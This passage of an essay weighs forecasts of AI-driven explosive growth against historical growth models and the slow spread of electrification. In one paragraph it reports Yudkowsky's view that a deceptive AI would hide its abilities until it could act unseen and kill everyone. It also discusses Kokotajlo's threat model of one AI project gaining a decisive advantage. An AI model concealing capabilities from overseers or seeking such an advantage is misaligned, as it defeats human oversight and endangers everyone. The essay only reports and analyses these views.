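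Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in research also applies to a whole economy. If building, training and legislation had to happen in sequence and still took five years in total, the changes of 1760 to 1860 could have happened at most twenty times faster, even with instant invention. A tenfold speed-up of the whole economy therefore seems conceivable, but a hundredfold one is plausible only for the parts that consist mainly of thinking and software.

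Kokotajlo's argument depends on this unevenness. He assumes the slogan is right and points out that a lead of four months to three years over rivals would then equal about thirty years of progress at the old pace. He thinks any great power with a thirty-year lead in the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world. Inventions leaked, however, so such leads didn't arise. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater still left for America in 1789. Within two years he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Arkwright opened his first.

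Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to stay at roughly their present speed while innovation accelerates, so a lead could grow dangerously large. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. On this basis, he put the chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reports that he found an important flaw in one of his key arguments a few months later. Stolen software could also close a gap faster than stolen blueprints did. Slater had to rebuild Arkwright's machines from memory, while a thief with a copy of an AI model and enough chips could run it the same day.

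## Does the long record of economic growth point to another acceleration?

The world economy must have grown far more slowly for most of history than the 3 per cent a year that seems ordinary now. At 3 per cent, output doubles roughly every 25 years, and doubling at that pace since AD 1 would have multiplied it more than a trillion trillion times. Some forecasters infer from the past acceleration that growth could speed up again. They disagree about whether it sped up in a few separate steps or along one smooth curve, and about what could cause the next acceleration.

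### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) treats history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. He starts from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who extended them to before any records by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence, so output followed population. For the earliest period, Hanson uses genetic evidence that about 10,000 human ancestors were alive two million years ago. By the beginning of farming, there were about 4 million people. That 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, or about one every 230,000 years.

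The table gives the doubling times in the model he prefers. The growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, is an earlier mode for comparison. The 6.3 years for industry is the doubling time that growth eventually reaches in the model, while actual output in 2000 was doubling about every 15 years. The last column shows 6.3 years divided by each speed-up.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time, if the next speed-up is the same |
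|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | n/a | n/a |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 16 days |

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), a popular version of the argument, Hanson rounds the doubling times to 250,000, 900 and 15 years and the speed-ups to 250 and 60. He concludes that the economy would soon double every week to a month. That is too short, because his rounded figures give a range of three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). A week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper much better.

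The forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks also depends on counting the Industrial Revolution as a single jump. Hanson fitted another model with an intermediate mode that doubles every 58 years, and its average error was almost the same, at 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent for the single-jump model. In this version, growth sped up 15-fold and then fourfold, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from three weeks to four years. An economy that doubled in four years would be growing faster than the world economy ever has, but Christiano would call it a slow takeoff.

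Events since 2000 count against Hanson's preferred model, which put the halfway point between the farming and industrial growth rates in 2020. Output should then have been doubling every 12.5 years, or growing about 5.7 per cent a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Hanson had warned that the model was poor at dates, because when fitted only to data up to 1900 it put the halfway point in 2060. He also estimated the next mode's date by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Comparing industry with hunting and farming gives 1996 and 1976, both past when he wrote, and comparing it with brains gives 2072. In the December 2000 version he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which is about as much as two earlier transitions between human economies can support.

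Hanson has reasons to expect AI to start the next mode. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so an invention that replaced human labour would affect nearly everything, whereas even a huge improvement in farming or mining would now change only a small part of the economy. Factories could make machine workers much faster than parents can raise and educate children. Computing also gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, and a larger computer industry would improve its products faster still. He thinks growth would accelerate even if the machines never became more intelligent than people, so his route to rapid growth is quite different from Good's intelligence explosion.

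### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves describe accelerations without explaining them. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers an explanation based on two assumptions. One comes from Malthus: when technology improves, population grows until income falls back to subsistence. The other is that more people have more ideas, and that anyone can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. In symbols,

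$$Y = A L^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{Y}{L} = \text{a constant}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cL$$

Here Y is output, L is population, A is technology and c is a constant. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. For income to stay at subsistence, A has to grow in step with L^(1−α), so population grows at the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. Putting in the third equation gives

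$$\frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,L$$

The growth rate of population is thus proportional to its size. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the one after that 250, and so on, so population would become infinite within 2,000 years. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth, and it also fitted the size of British warships before the *Great Eastern*.

Kremer also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which had no contact with one another for about ten thousand years after the seas rose. Technology and population grew faster where there were more people to begin with. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of a growth curve, but there are very few such societies, and they differed in many ways besides population.

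Hyperbolic growth curves give absurd predictions when taken literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since AD 1 and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked eight years later at 2.1 per cent a year and has since halved. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) applies a similar curve to world output. Its formula fits the estimates for AD 1 to 1973 almost perfectly but reaches infinity in July 2005. For 2000, only 27 years after the last of those estimates, it gives output of about $560 trillion at 1990 prices, some fifteen times the actual figure.

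### Roodman's curve and the missing acceleration

David Roodman made the most careful attempt of this kind while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people produced perhaps $400 each, to 2019, when the total was about $74 trillion. His basic equation makes the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power:

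$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = s\,Y^{B}$$

If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows Kremer's rule. With any B above 0, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Roodman's best estimate is about 0.55, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68, times as long as the last.

Roodman then added random shocks to the model, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything after it. In simulations that begin in 10,000 BC, one economy reaches infinite output by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. In simulations that begin in 2019, the median year of infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson, who worked with Roodman, summarises the model as giving a 50 per cent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

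Roodman tested his model by fitting it to data up to a given date and comparing the next observation with its prediction. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the model predicted. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. The smooth version of his curve implies growth of about 6.4 per cent a year in 2019 and 8.5 per cent in 2026. Output would rise by some 70 per cent between those years, compared with about a fifth if it grew at just under 3 per cent a year.

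Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives 2047 as the median date for an explosion, when output would become infinite. He also considers it reasonable, given present conditions, to expect growth to settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population levels off and poor countries catch up with rich ones. He takes the conflict between these forecasts as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume. He doesn't expect infinite output, which is impossible if only because new methods take time to spread. The 2047 date is best read as the date by which growth must have departed from its long-run pattern, and the figures since 1990 suggest that it already has.

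### Why the loop stopped, and how AI might restart it

The most likely explanation is that richer people stopped having more children. Roodman shows why this kind of reinvestment matters with a simple economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can therefore add four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6. Tripling every input raises output ninefold, to 36.

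Each link in that chain has to hold. Robert Solow's growth model, which economists have taught since the 1950s, assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates however rich a society becomes, and it settles into steady growth. Solow once mocked models in which growth keeps accelerating for predicting that output would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". For most of history the link from output to population was strong, because extra food kept more children alive. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, one country after another went through the demographic transition, in which death rates fell and then birth rates did too, even as incomes rose.

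Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the link between output and population explains both the long acceleration in growth and its end. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. If ideas get harder to find, sustaining that rate takes a steadily increasing number of researchers, which rising population and education supplied. Kremer's mechanism predicts that growth will stop accelerating once extra output stops producing extra people, so the slowdown refutes Roodman's curve as a forecast but not the mechanism itself.

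Human biology would have slowed growth eventually anyway. If every couple raised eight children and a generation took 25 years, population would double only every 12.5 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes the same point, and adds that the limit might not apply if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. A company that earned more could then buy more machine labour, as a farming family with a good harvest could once feed more children.

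Full automation would not make growth explosive at once. Suppose that machines do all the work, that every $3 of machines produces $1 of output a year, that a quarter of output goes into new machines and that 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. New machines then add about 8.3 per cent to the stock each year, so after wear the stock, and output with it, grows by 3.3 per cent, which is hardly faster than now. If technology makes the machines twice as productive, growth rises to about 12 per cent, and a second doubling raises it to about 28 per cent. In today's economy, better technology mostly makes people richer without speeding up growth for long, because the supply of workers doesn't respond. In an automated economy, it would raise the growth rate itself, and some of the extra output could pay for more research.

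Davidson counts growth above 30 per cent a year as explosive. At that rate, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. In theory, growth could be that fast if AI could do nearly everything people do, including research and physical work, and if companies could keep making more of it. The historical record doesn't show that either condition will be met.

### How much is a guess?

No one measured world output in 5000 BC. Garfinkel found in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

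An error in a single population estimate can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. A widely used set of estimates gives a world population of about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, a clear acceleration. But historians could easily be wrong enough about AD 1 to reverse this result. If the true figure for that year was one and a half times as high, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed.

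Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off change fits the data at least as well. He also thinks Kremer exaggerated the role of new ideas in growth before modern times.

Christiano accepted most of Garfinkel's claims about the data but rejected his conclusion. He argued that discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes some evidence for a smooth acceleration but also some evidence against it, because growth in that period was slower than such an acceleration predicts. He added that models with separate growth modes ought to fit better because they have more adjustable parameters. Hanson's have eight, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, which makes Hanson's finding that a hyperbola fits with an average error of 10 per cent somewhat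 less significant. Christiano also thought that steady exponential modes fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data.

Roodman raised a different objection in a long comment on Garfinkel's post. He said Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in direct proportion to output (B equal to 1), although any B above zero is enough for an explosion. Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be in the past, but he denied that this is reassuring. On Hanson's account, the last two changes of growth mode each sped growth up by a factor of a hundred or more, and a third like them would be as dramatic as anything on Roodman's curve.

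Garfinkel seems right that nobody can establish the shape of the growth curve from such data, and Roodman is right that this critique doesn't make a future acceleration unlikely. The argument for one rests mainly on the theory that greater output once supported more people, who produced more ideas, and that AI could take the place of those people. The argument could hold even if every figure from before 1500 is wrong, but it would fail if AI turned out to be a poor substitute for workers, however well the curve fit the ancient data.

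### Bottlenecks and new forecasts

In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. They found three reasons to think so: AI workers could restore the old loop, their number could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks quickly would itself raise output greatly. They then considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

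Bottlenecks are probably the hardest of the nine to assess, because their effect depends heavily on how well abundant labour can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose that labour earns two-thirds of income and that AI increases the amount of labour a thousandfold while machines, buildings and energy stay the same. If labour can replace those other inputs fairly easily, as textbook models usually assume (an elasticity of substitution of 1), output rises by 1,000^(2/3), or a hundredfold. If labour is only half as good a substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), output roughly triples, and adding more labour would raise it hardly any further. Even a tripling would be a huge change, and some of the extra output could go into building the missing machines, but growth would then be limited by how fast they could be built.

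Historical data can't settle which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has seen labour become a thousand times more abundant than capital. Forecasts therefore remain very far apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of them against an assumed trend of 2.07 per cent growth a year. Compounding its growth rates from 2026 to 2045 gives these results:

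| Scenario | Growth | Output after 20 years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2.07% a year | 1.5 times |
| Small effect from AI | 2.19% for ten years, then trend | 1.5 times |
| Larger effect from AI | 2.74% for ten years, then trend | 1.6 times |
| Intelligence explosion | Rising steadily from 2.07% to 18% | 6.6 times |

The row with the fastest growth is a toned-down version of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He thought growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more, with output "quite possibly" doubling several times a year. The two modest forecasts barely differ from the trend, and even the explosive scenario starts at an ordinary rate, so growth figures for 2026 or 2027 could not show which forecast was right.

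### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by Forethought, argues that AI will probably bring a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. This is the slow end of the "10 to 100 times faster" slogan, but it is a forecast of technological progress and not necessarily of economic output.

To show how disorienting that would be, they imagine the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote of the real crisis that if the president and his advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a far riskier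 course.

One argument for another acceleration compares the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. For AI, the cost of running a model of given ability falls roughly tenfold a year, and the supply of chips to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. At first, AI would contribute much less research effort than humans, so the total would hardly change. Once the AI contribution matched the human one, growth in AI effort would largely determine growth in the total.

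MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing more than 500 times as fast as human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. The ratio falls to about 80 if we count doublings instead, since AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles once in 18 years. This barely weakens their argument, because the difference is still very large.

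They then estimate that fitting a century of progress into the decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, allowing for ideas that get harder to find and researchers who duplicate each other's work. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Research effort would still grow about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in ten years, which they calculate would be enough for over 300 years of progress.

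That leaves a very wide margin, and experiments could use up most of it. Laboratories need equipment, and drug trials take years however clever their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times as much thinking. But if experiments limit research as strictly as machines limited output in the second case above, even a million times as much thinking would not be enough. They reply that AI could choose better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. This is plausible for materials or protein structures and less so for the long-term effects of a drug in people.

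MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and similar fields while medicine barely advanced. That makes the forecast easier to fulfil, but the result would be less like the century they describe, which brought penicillin, jet aircraft and the contraceptive pill. The forecast starts when AI research effort matches human effort. They think this is likely within two decades, but trends in computing costs are much weaker evidence for that timing than for what would follow.

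If the progress comes, they expect an "industrial explosion" to follow, in which robots build factories that build more robots. They expect growth to speed up gradually at first, because human workers would have to assemble the first robots.

### Can output measure a takeoff?

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Christiano's four-year test also relies on output. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether a takeoff would show up in output at all.

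Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until a very powerful AI kills everyone within seconds. He thinks world output tends to return to its trend because so many separate things determine it. For example, researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day, and most of the remaining time is spent on testing, approval and manufacture, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He expects this pattern to hold until an AI can bypass such obstacles altogether. He also expects a deceptive AI to conceal its abilities and to act only once it can hide everything it does.

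Steady growth therefore doesn't count against Yudkowsky, but it doesn't support him over Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the same figures. His claim that output resists change is reasonable for vaccines and other regulated products. It is less convincing for software, where a company can start using a better tool within days, and it doesn't answer Christiano's point that weaker AI would become valuable first.

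A related argument in a 2020 post by Kokotajlo doesn't require a sudden takeoff. For people who want to prevent a catastrophe, he argues, the most important moment is the one after which they can no longer change the outcome, and it could come well before growth accelerates. The Manhattan Project, for example, took well under 1 per cent of American output in the years it ran, too little to detect in the growth figures, yet it changed which countries could threaten which. An AI company or government could similarly gain a decisive advantage in hacking, persuasion or weapons while the economy grew at its usual rate.

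A gradual takeoff could also be hard to see in output for some time, as the growth of steam power was in Britain. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. If this sector started at 0.1 per cent of world output and doubled every year, it would add less than 1 point a year for the first three years, an amount that ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide. Three years after that, it would add about 6 points.

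## How long does a new technology take to spread, and is AI different?

An automated part of the economy can double every year only if people keep finding uses for it at that pace. Most past technologies spread far more slowly. American factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power, and people who expect AI to change the economy gradually often cite that delay. Others reply that electrification required rebuilding factories, while AI is software that a company can start using in an afternoon.

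### From one shaft to many motors

In 1987 Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David thought electricity had once been in the same position. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) noted that 1900 was about as long after Edison's first light bulbs and power stations as 1990 was after the first microprocessors. In 1900 electricity still drove only about 5 per cent of factory machinery.

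The figures in this table come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The last column is the rise in output per hour of work over the previous ten years.

| Year | Electric motors in factories, horsepower | Electric share of factory power | Steam share | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 16,000 | 0.3% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 475,000 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
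| 1909 | 4.6 million | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| 1919 | 15.6 million | 53% | 41% | 12% |
| 1929 | 33.8 million | 78% | 18% | 72% |

Motor capacity grew 33-fold between 1899 and 1919, doubling about every four years, but output per hour rose no faster than before. Output per hour surged in the 1920s, when motor capacity only about doubled.

The reason is how factories used their motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which one steam engine or waterwheel turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

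At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This let them shut down one department while another worked, and it typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Finally, manufacturers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Engineers were already debating this step in 1895, but it became the usual method only after the First World War.

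The main benefit of electric drive came from removing the shafts, not from cheaper power. Even free power would probably have cut the cost of a factory's products by only about 5 per cent. Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, cranes could use the space overhead, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machines, workers and floor space. The head of a locomotive works said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

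Some manufacturers understood the advantage of electricity about twenty years before it showed up in national productivity, so ignorance can explain only part of the delay.

### Why factories waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start of factory electrification largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory, whose building is already paid for, can make a batch of goods for $90. A new electric factory would cost $100 a batch, with $70 for production and $30 towards the building, so the owner will keep the old one. A company that needs a new factory anyway will choose an electric one, because a new factory with shafts would cost $120 a batch.

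Under these conditions, a better technology spreads only as fast as companies build new factories. If factories last forty years and the industry isn't growing, owners replace one in forty each year. The investment boom of the 1920s sped this up. The new factories could be single-storey with lighter walls, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

Other obstacles disappeared at around the same time. In 1909 factories had to generate their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919 power companies supplied the electricity for 57 per cent of it, at substantially lower real prices. Manufacturers also had to adapt machine tools to run on individual motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done so for only 30 per cent of their models.

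Labour became expensive too. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws stopped this migration. After 1920, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff.

David and Wright think this coincidence made productivity growth in the 1920s extraordinary. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. David had earlier estimated that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

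The forty-year delay with electricity is a poor estimate for other technologies. It depended on how long factories lasted and when power became cheap, but also on a war and a change in immigration law that had nothing to do with electricity. David himself warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally. The gap between installing a technology and reorganising work around it carries over best, because a company can do the first without the second.

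### Adoption lags across countries

For their 2010 paper *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. The technologies included steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average delay was more than a century for steamships and less than ten years for the internet. It was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

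Part of that trend may appear only because Comin and Hobijn's data ended in 2003. A technology from 1983 could not show a lag of more than twenty years, even if some countries took longer to adopt it. But they found lags getting shorter throughout the period, long before computers, so the cutoff probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

Forecasters can easily confuse Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average with the forty years of electrification. Their average measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, and slow arrivals in poor countries raised it. The forty years were a delay in American factories after electricity had arrived. By the first measure, AI has almost no lag, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. Its quick arrival is little help in predicting when it will change those countries' economies.

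In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri measured how intensively countries used technologies once they had them. Poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. A country might get its first telephones soon after everyone else and still have very few per person decades later. Comin and Mestieri concluded that differences in intensity explain much of the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the twentieth century. The same could happen with AI if lawyers in Lagos and London have the same chatbot but only the London firms rebuild their services around it.

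### Electricity in the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that depth of use also matters in war. They object that writers on military AI usually treat it as a narrow invention, like the aircraft carrier or the nuclear bomb. They think it will be closer to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such technologies are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

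Armed forces used electricity for radio, searchlights, submarine engines and aiming guns. Electricity also made factories more productive, so a country with electrified industry could produce more weapons of every kind. These changes took many decades to spread through the branches of the military. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to have similarly broad, delayed and partly indirect effects.

They also argue that such technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry to draw on. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had few electrical companies and engineers, and its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. So it couldn't electrify its forces as thoroughly as Britain did. If AI is similar, a country with weak AI companies will find it hard to overtake the leaders by buying or copying a few systems.

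This helps correct the idea that someone could win an AI arms race in a year, but a comparison of Britain and Russia can't establish a general rule. Russia also couldn't copy Britain's power stations and electrical engineers, whereas an army with the necessary chips and staff can download and run an AI model that its developer has published. That would probably let the army adopt particular weapons sooner, but it wouldn't do much to help it reorganise intelligence, supply and repair work around AI more quickly.

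### Old technologies and the end of the workhorse

The historian David Edgerton thinks most histories of technology make change look faster than it was. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that they are mostly about invention. They date a technology to its first appearance, when hardly anyone used it, and cover little of the period when it was in wide use. Steam power, for example, is associated with the eighteenth century but was far more important in 1900 than in 1800.

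Old technologies also persist alongside new ones. The German army, remembered for its tanks, took over half a million horses into the Soviet Union in 1941. Devine learned of a shoe factory in Maine that ran its machines from an electrically driven line shaft until 1962, about forty years after the method became obsolete.

Edgerton adds that wide use doesn't prove a technology is important. Its importance depends on how much better it is than the best alternative, and people often have a good one. Germany's V-2 rocket was a spectacular invention, but by his account more people died as forced labourers making it than were killed by it, and the same resources would have bought many aircraft. For AI, this suggests asking how much better a chatbot's answers are than the web searches they replaced, as well as how many people use it.

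Edgerton's examples show that old methods can survive for a long time, but not that they always do. In his 2025 essay *Horses*, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues by contrast that engines improved steadily but became good enough to replace horses quite suddenly. By his account, engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries after 1700, and for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared.

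The rate of improvement is about right, since steam engines' coal use fell by an average of about 15 per cent a decade from Newcomen's time to the early twentieth century. But the number of horses fell more slowly than Jones says. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, by 1950 the number of American horses was 70 per cent below its peak, and by 1960 it was 85 per cent below. Since the number in 1930 was no higher than the peak, it fell by at most 70 per cent over the next twenty years, rather than the 90 per cent Jones gives.

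Engines had to become more versatile as well as more efficient. The first petrol tractors were enormous machines that could plough but couldn't weed a field of growing crops, according to the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, whom a reader quotes in the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Smaller and more flexible designs came later, notably the Farmall of 1924. Even in 1940, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules.

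The corrected story supports both sides. Tractors took about half a century to replace horses on American farms, which is a normal speed for a major technology. But a farmer who assumed that engines would never replace horses because they had failed to for so long would have been badly wrong. Tractors spread slowly at first because a farmer who bought one still had to feed horses for the work it couldn't do. That changed when one machine could do all of a horse's jobs. Likewise, an employer using AI that does nine-tenths of a job may still have to pay a person, and most of the saving may come only when AI can do the last tenth.

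### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electrification to argue that each step between a new AI method and a reorganised workplace has its own speed limit. A better model can come out every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to find out whether it is safe.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed about two-thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had noticed without it. Its poor performance became clear only after hospitals used it, and that sort of evidence takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of about fifty systems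 that make consequential predictions about individuals, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

People can be slow to change even when safety isn't a concern. In August 2025, eleven months after the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of paying users had been using reasoning models on a given day. Most people weren't using a better tool that was a click away. Within days of the launch of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, those shares rose to 7 and 24 per cent. Use rose this quickly because OpenAI could change the default setting for everyone at once, which no maker of electric motors could have done.

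Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption is strongest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are cautious. It is weaker for programming, where anyone can run the code and see within minutes whether it works. Their explanation implies that adoption should be fast wherever checking is quick, so rapid change would refute them if it happened in hospitals, but not if it happened in the software industry.

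### Why AI might spread faster

Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor have concentrated on the fact that AI customers, unlike many factories that switched to electricity, don't have to build anything. In the factory example above, there would be no $30 building to pay for, so it would make sense to switch as soon as the new method cost less than the $90 needed to run the old one. AI companies do have to build data centres, but their customers can share these from the start, much as factories could share power stations after 1914. This removes one of the main causes of the delay in electrification, but not all of them. Many companies have records scattered across old databases, or rules about who may see them, and these can be as hard to change as the shafts on a factory ceiling.

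AI may also be able to help install itself. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company encouraged factories to use its electricity by lending them motors and sending engineers to set them up free of charge, because electricity didn't automatically make factories more productive. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company as a new employee would, with much less of the tedious work that today's chatbots require. He thinks many companies may still be struggling to integrate weaker models when this happens, so the economic effect could be abrupt even if AI improves smoothly.

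In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for what AI couldn't yet do. Companies hire people all the time, he pointed out, even though new employees are expensive to find and slow to train, and may turn out badly. An AI as capable as a person could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. He argued that businesses weren't rushing to employ such AI because it didn't exist yet.

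This is a good challenge because today's slow adoption of AI fits either explanation. Patel's view implies that adoption will jump once AI is reliable enough to work alone, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies that it will still take decades. Patel probably underestimates how much a company needs to hold somebody responsible for mistakes. Under established law, an employer can sue a contractor or dismiss an employee. But insurers and lawyers could settle who is responsible for an AI's mistakes in a few years if enough money depended on it.

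Another reply is that AI could have large effects before customers adopt it. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argued along these lines against Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025. A developer can use its own systems without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator, and Anthropic's researchers already report large gains from doing so. Jones describes the effect on his own work there. In 2024, he and his longer-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later he was getting 80 per cent fewer questions. By then Claude was answering about 30,000 a month, so staff were asking far more than before.

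Of the three replies, this one weakens the comparison with electricity the most. Electric motors couldn't design better motors, so what happened inside an electrical company affected the world only when it sold something. If AI can speed up AI research, slow adoption would limit its abilities only by reducing the money spent on chips. Even so, the economy might not change quickly. AI's abilities could advance far ahead of their use, and companies that started late would then adopt a much better technology than the early adopters had.

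### Users, hours and output in 2026

Measurements of AI's spread seem to contradict one another, mainly because they count different things.

| What is measured | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT worldwide | 1.2 billion | September 2026 |
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 55% | August 2025 |
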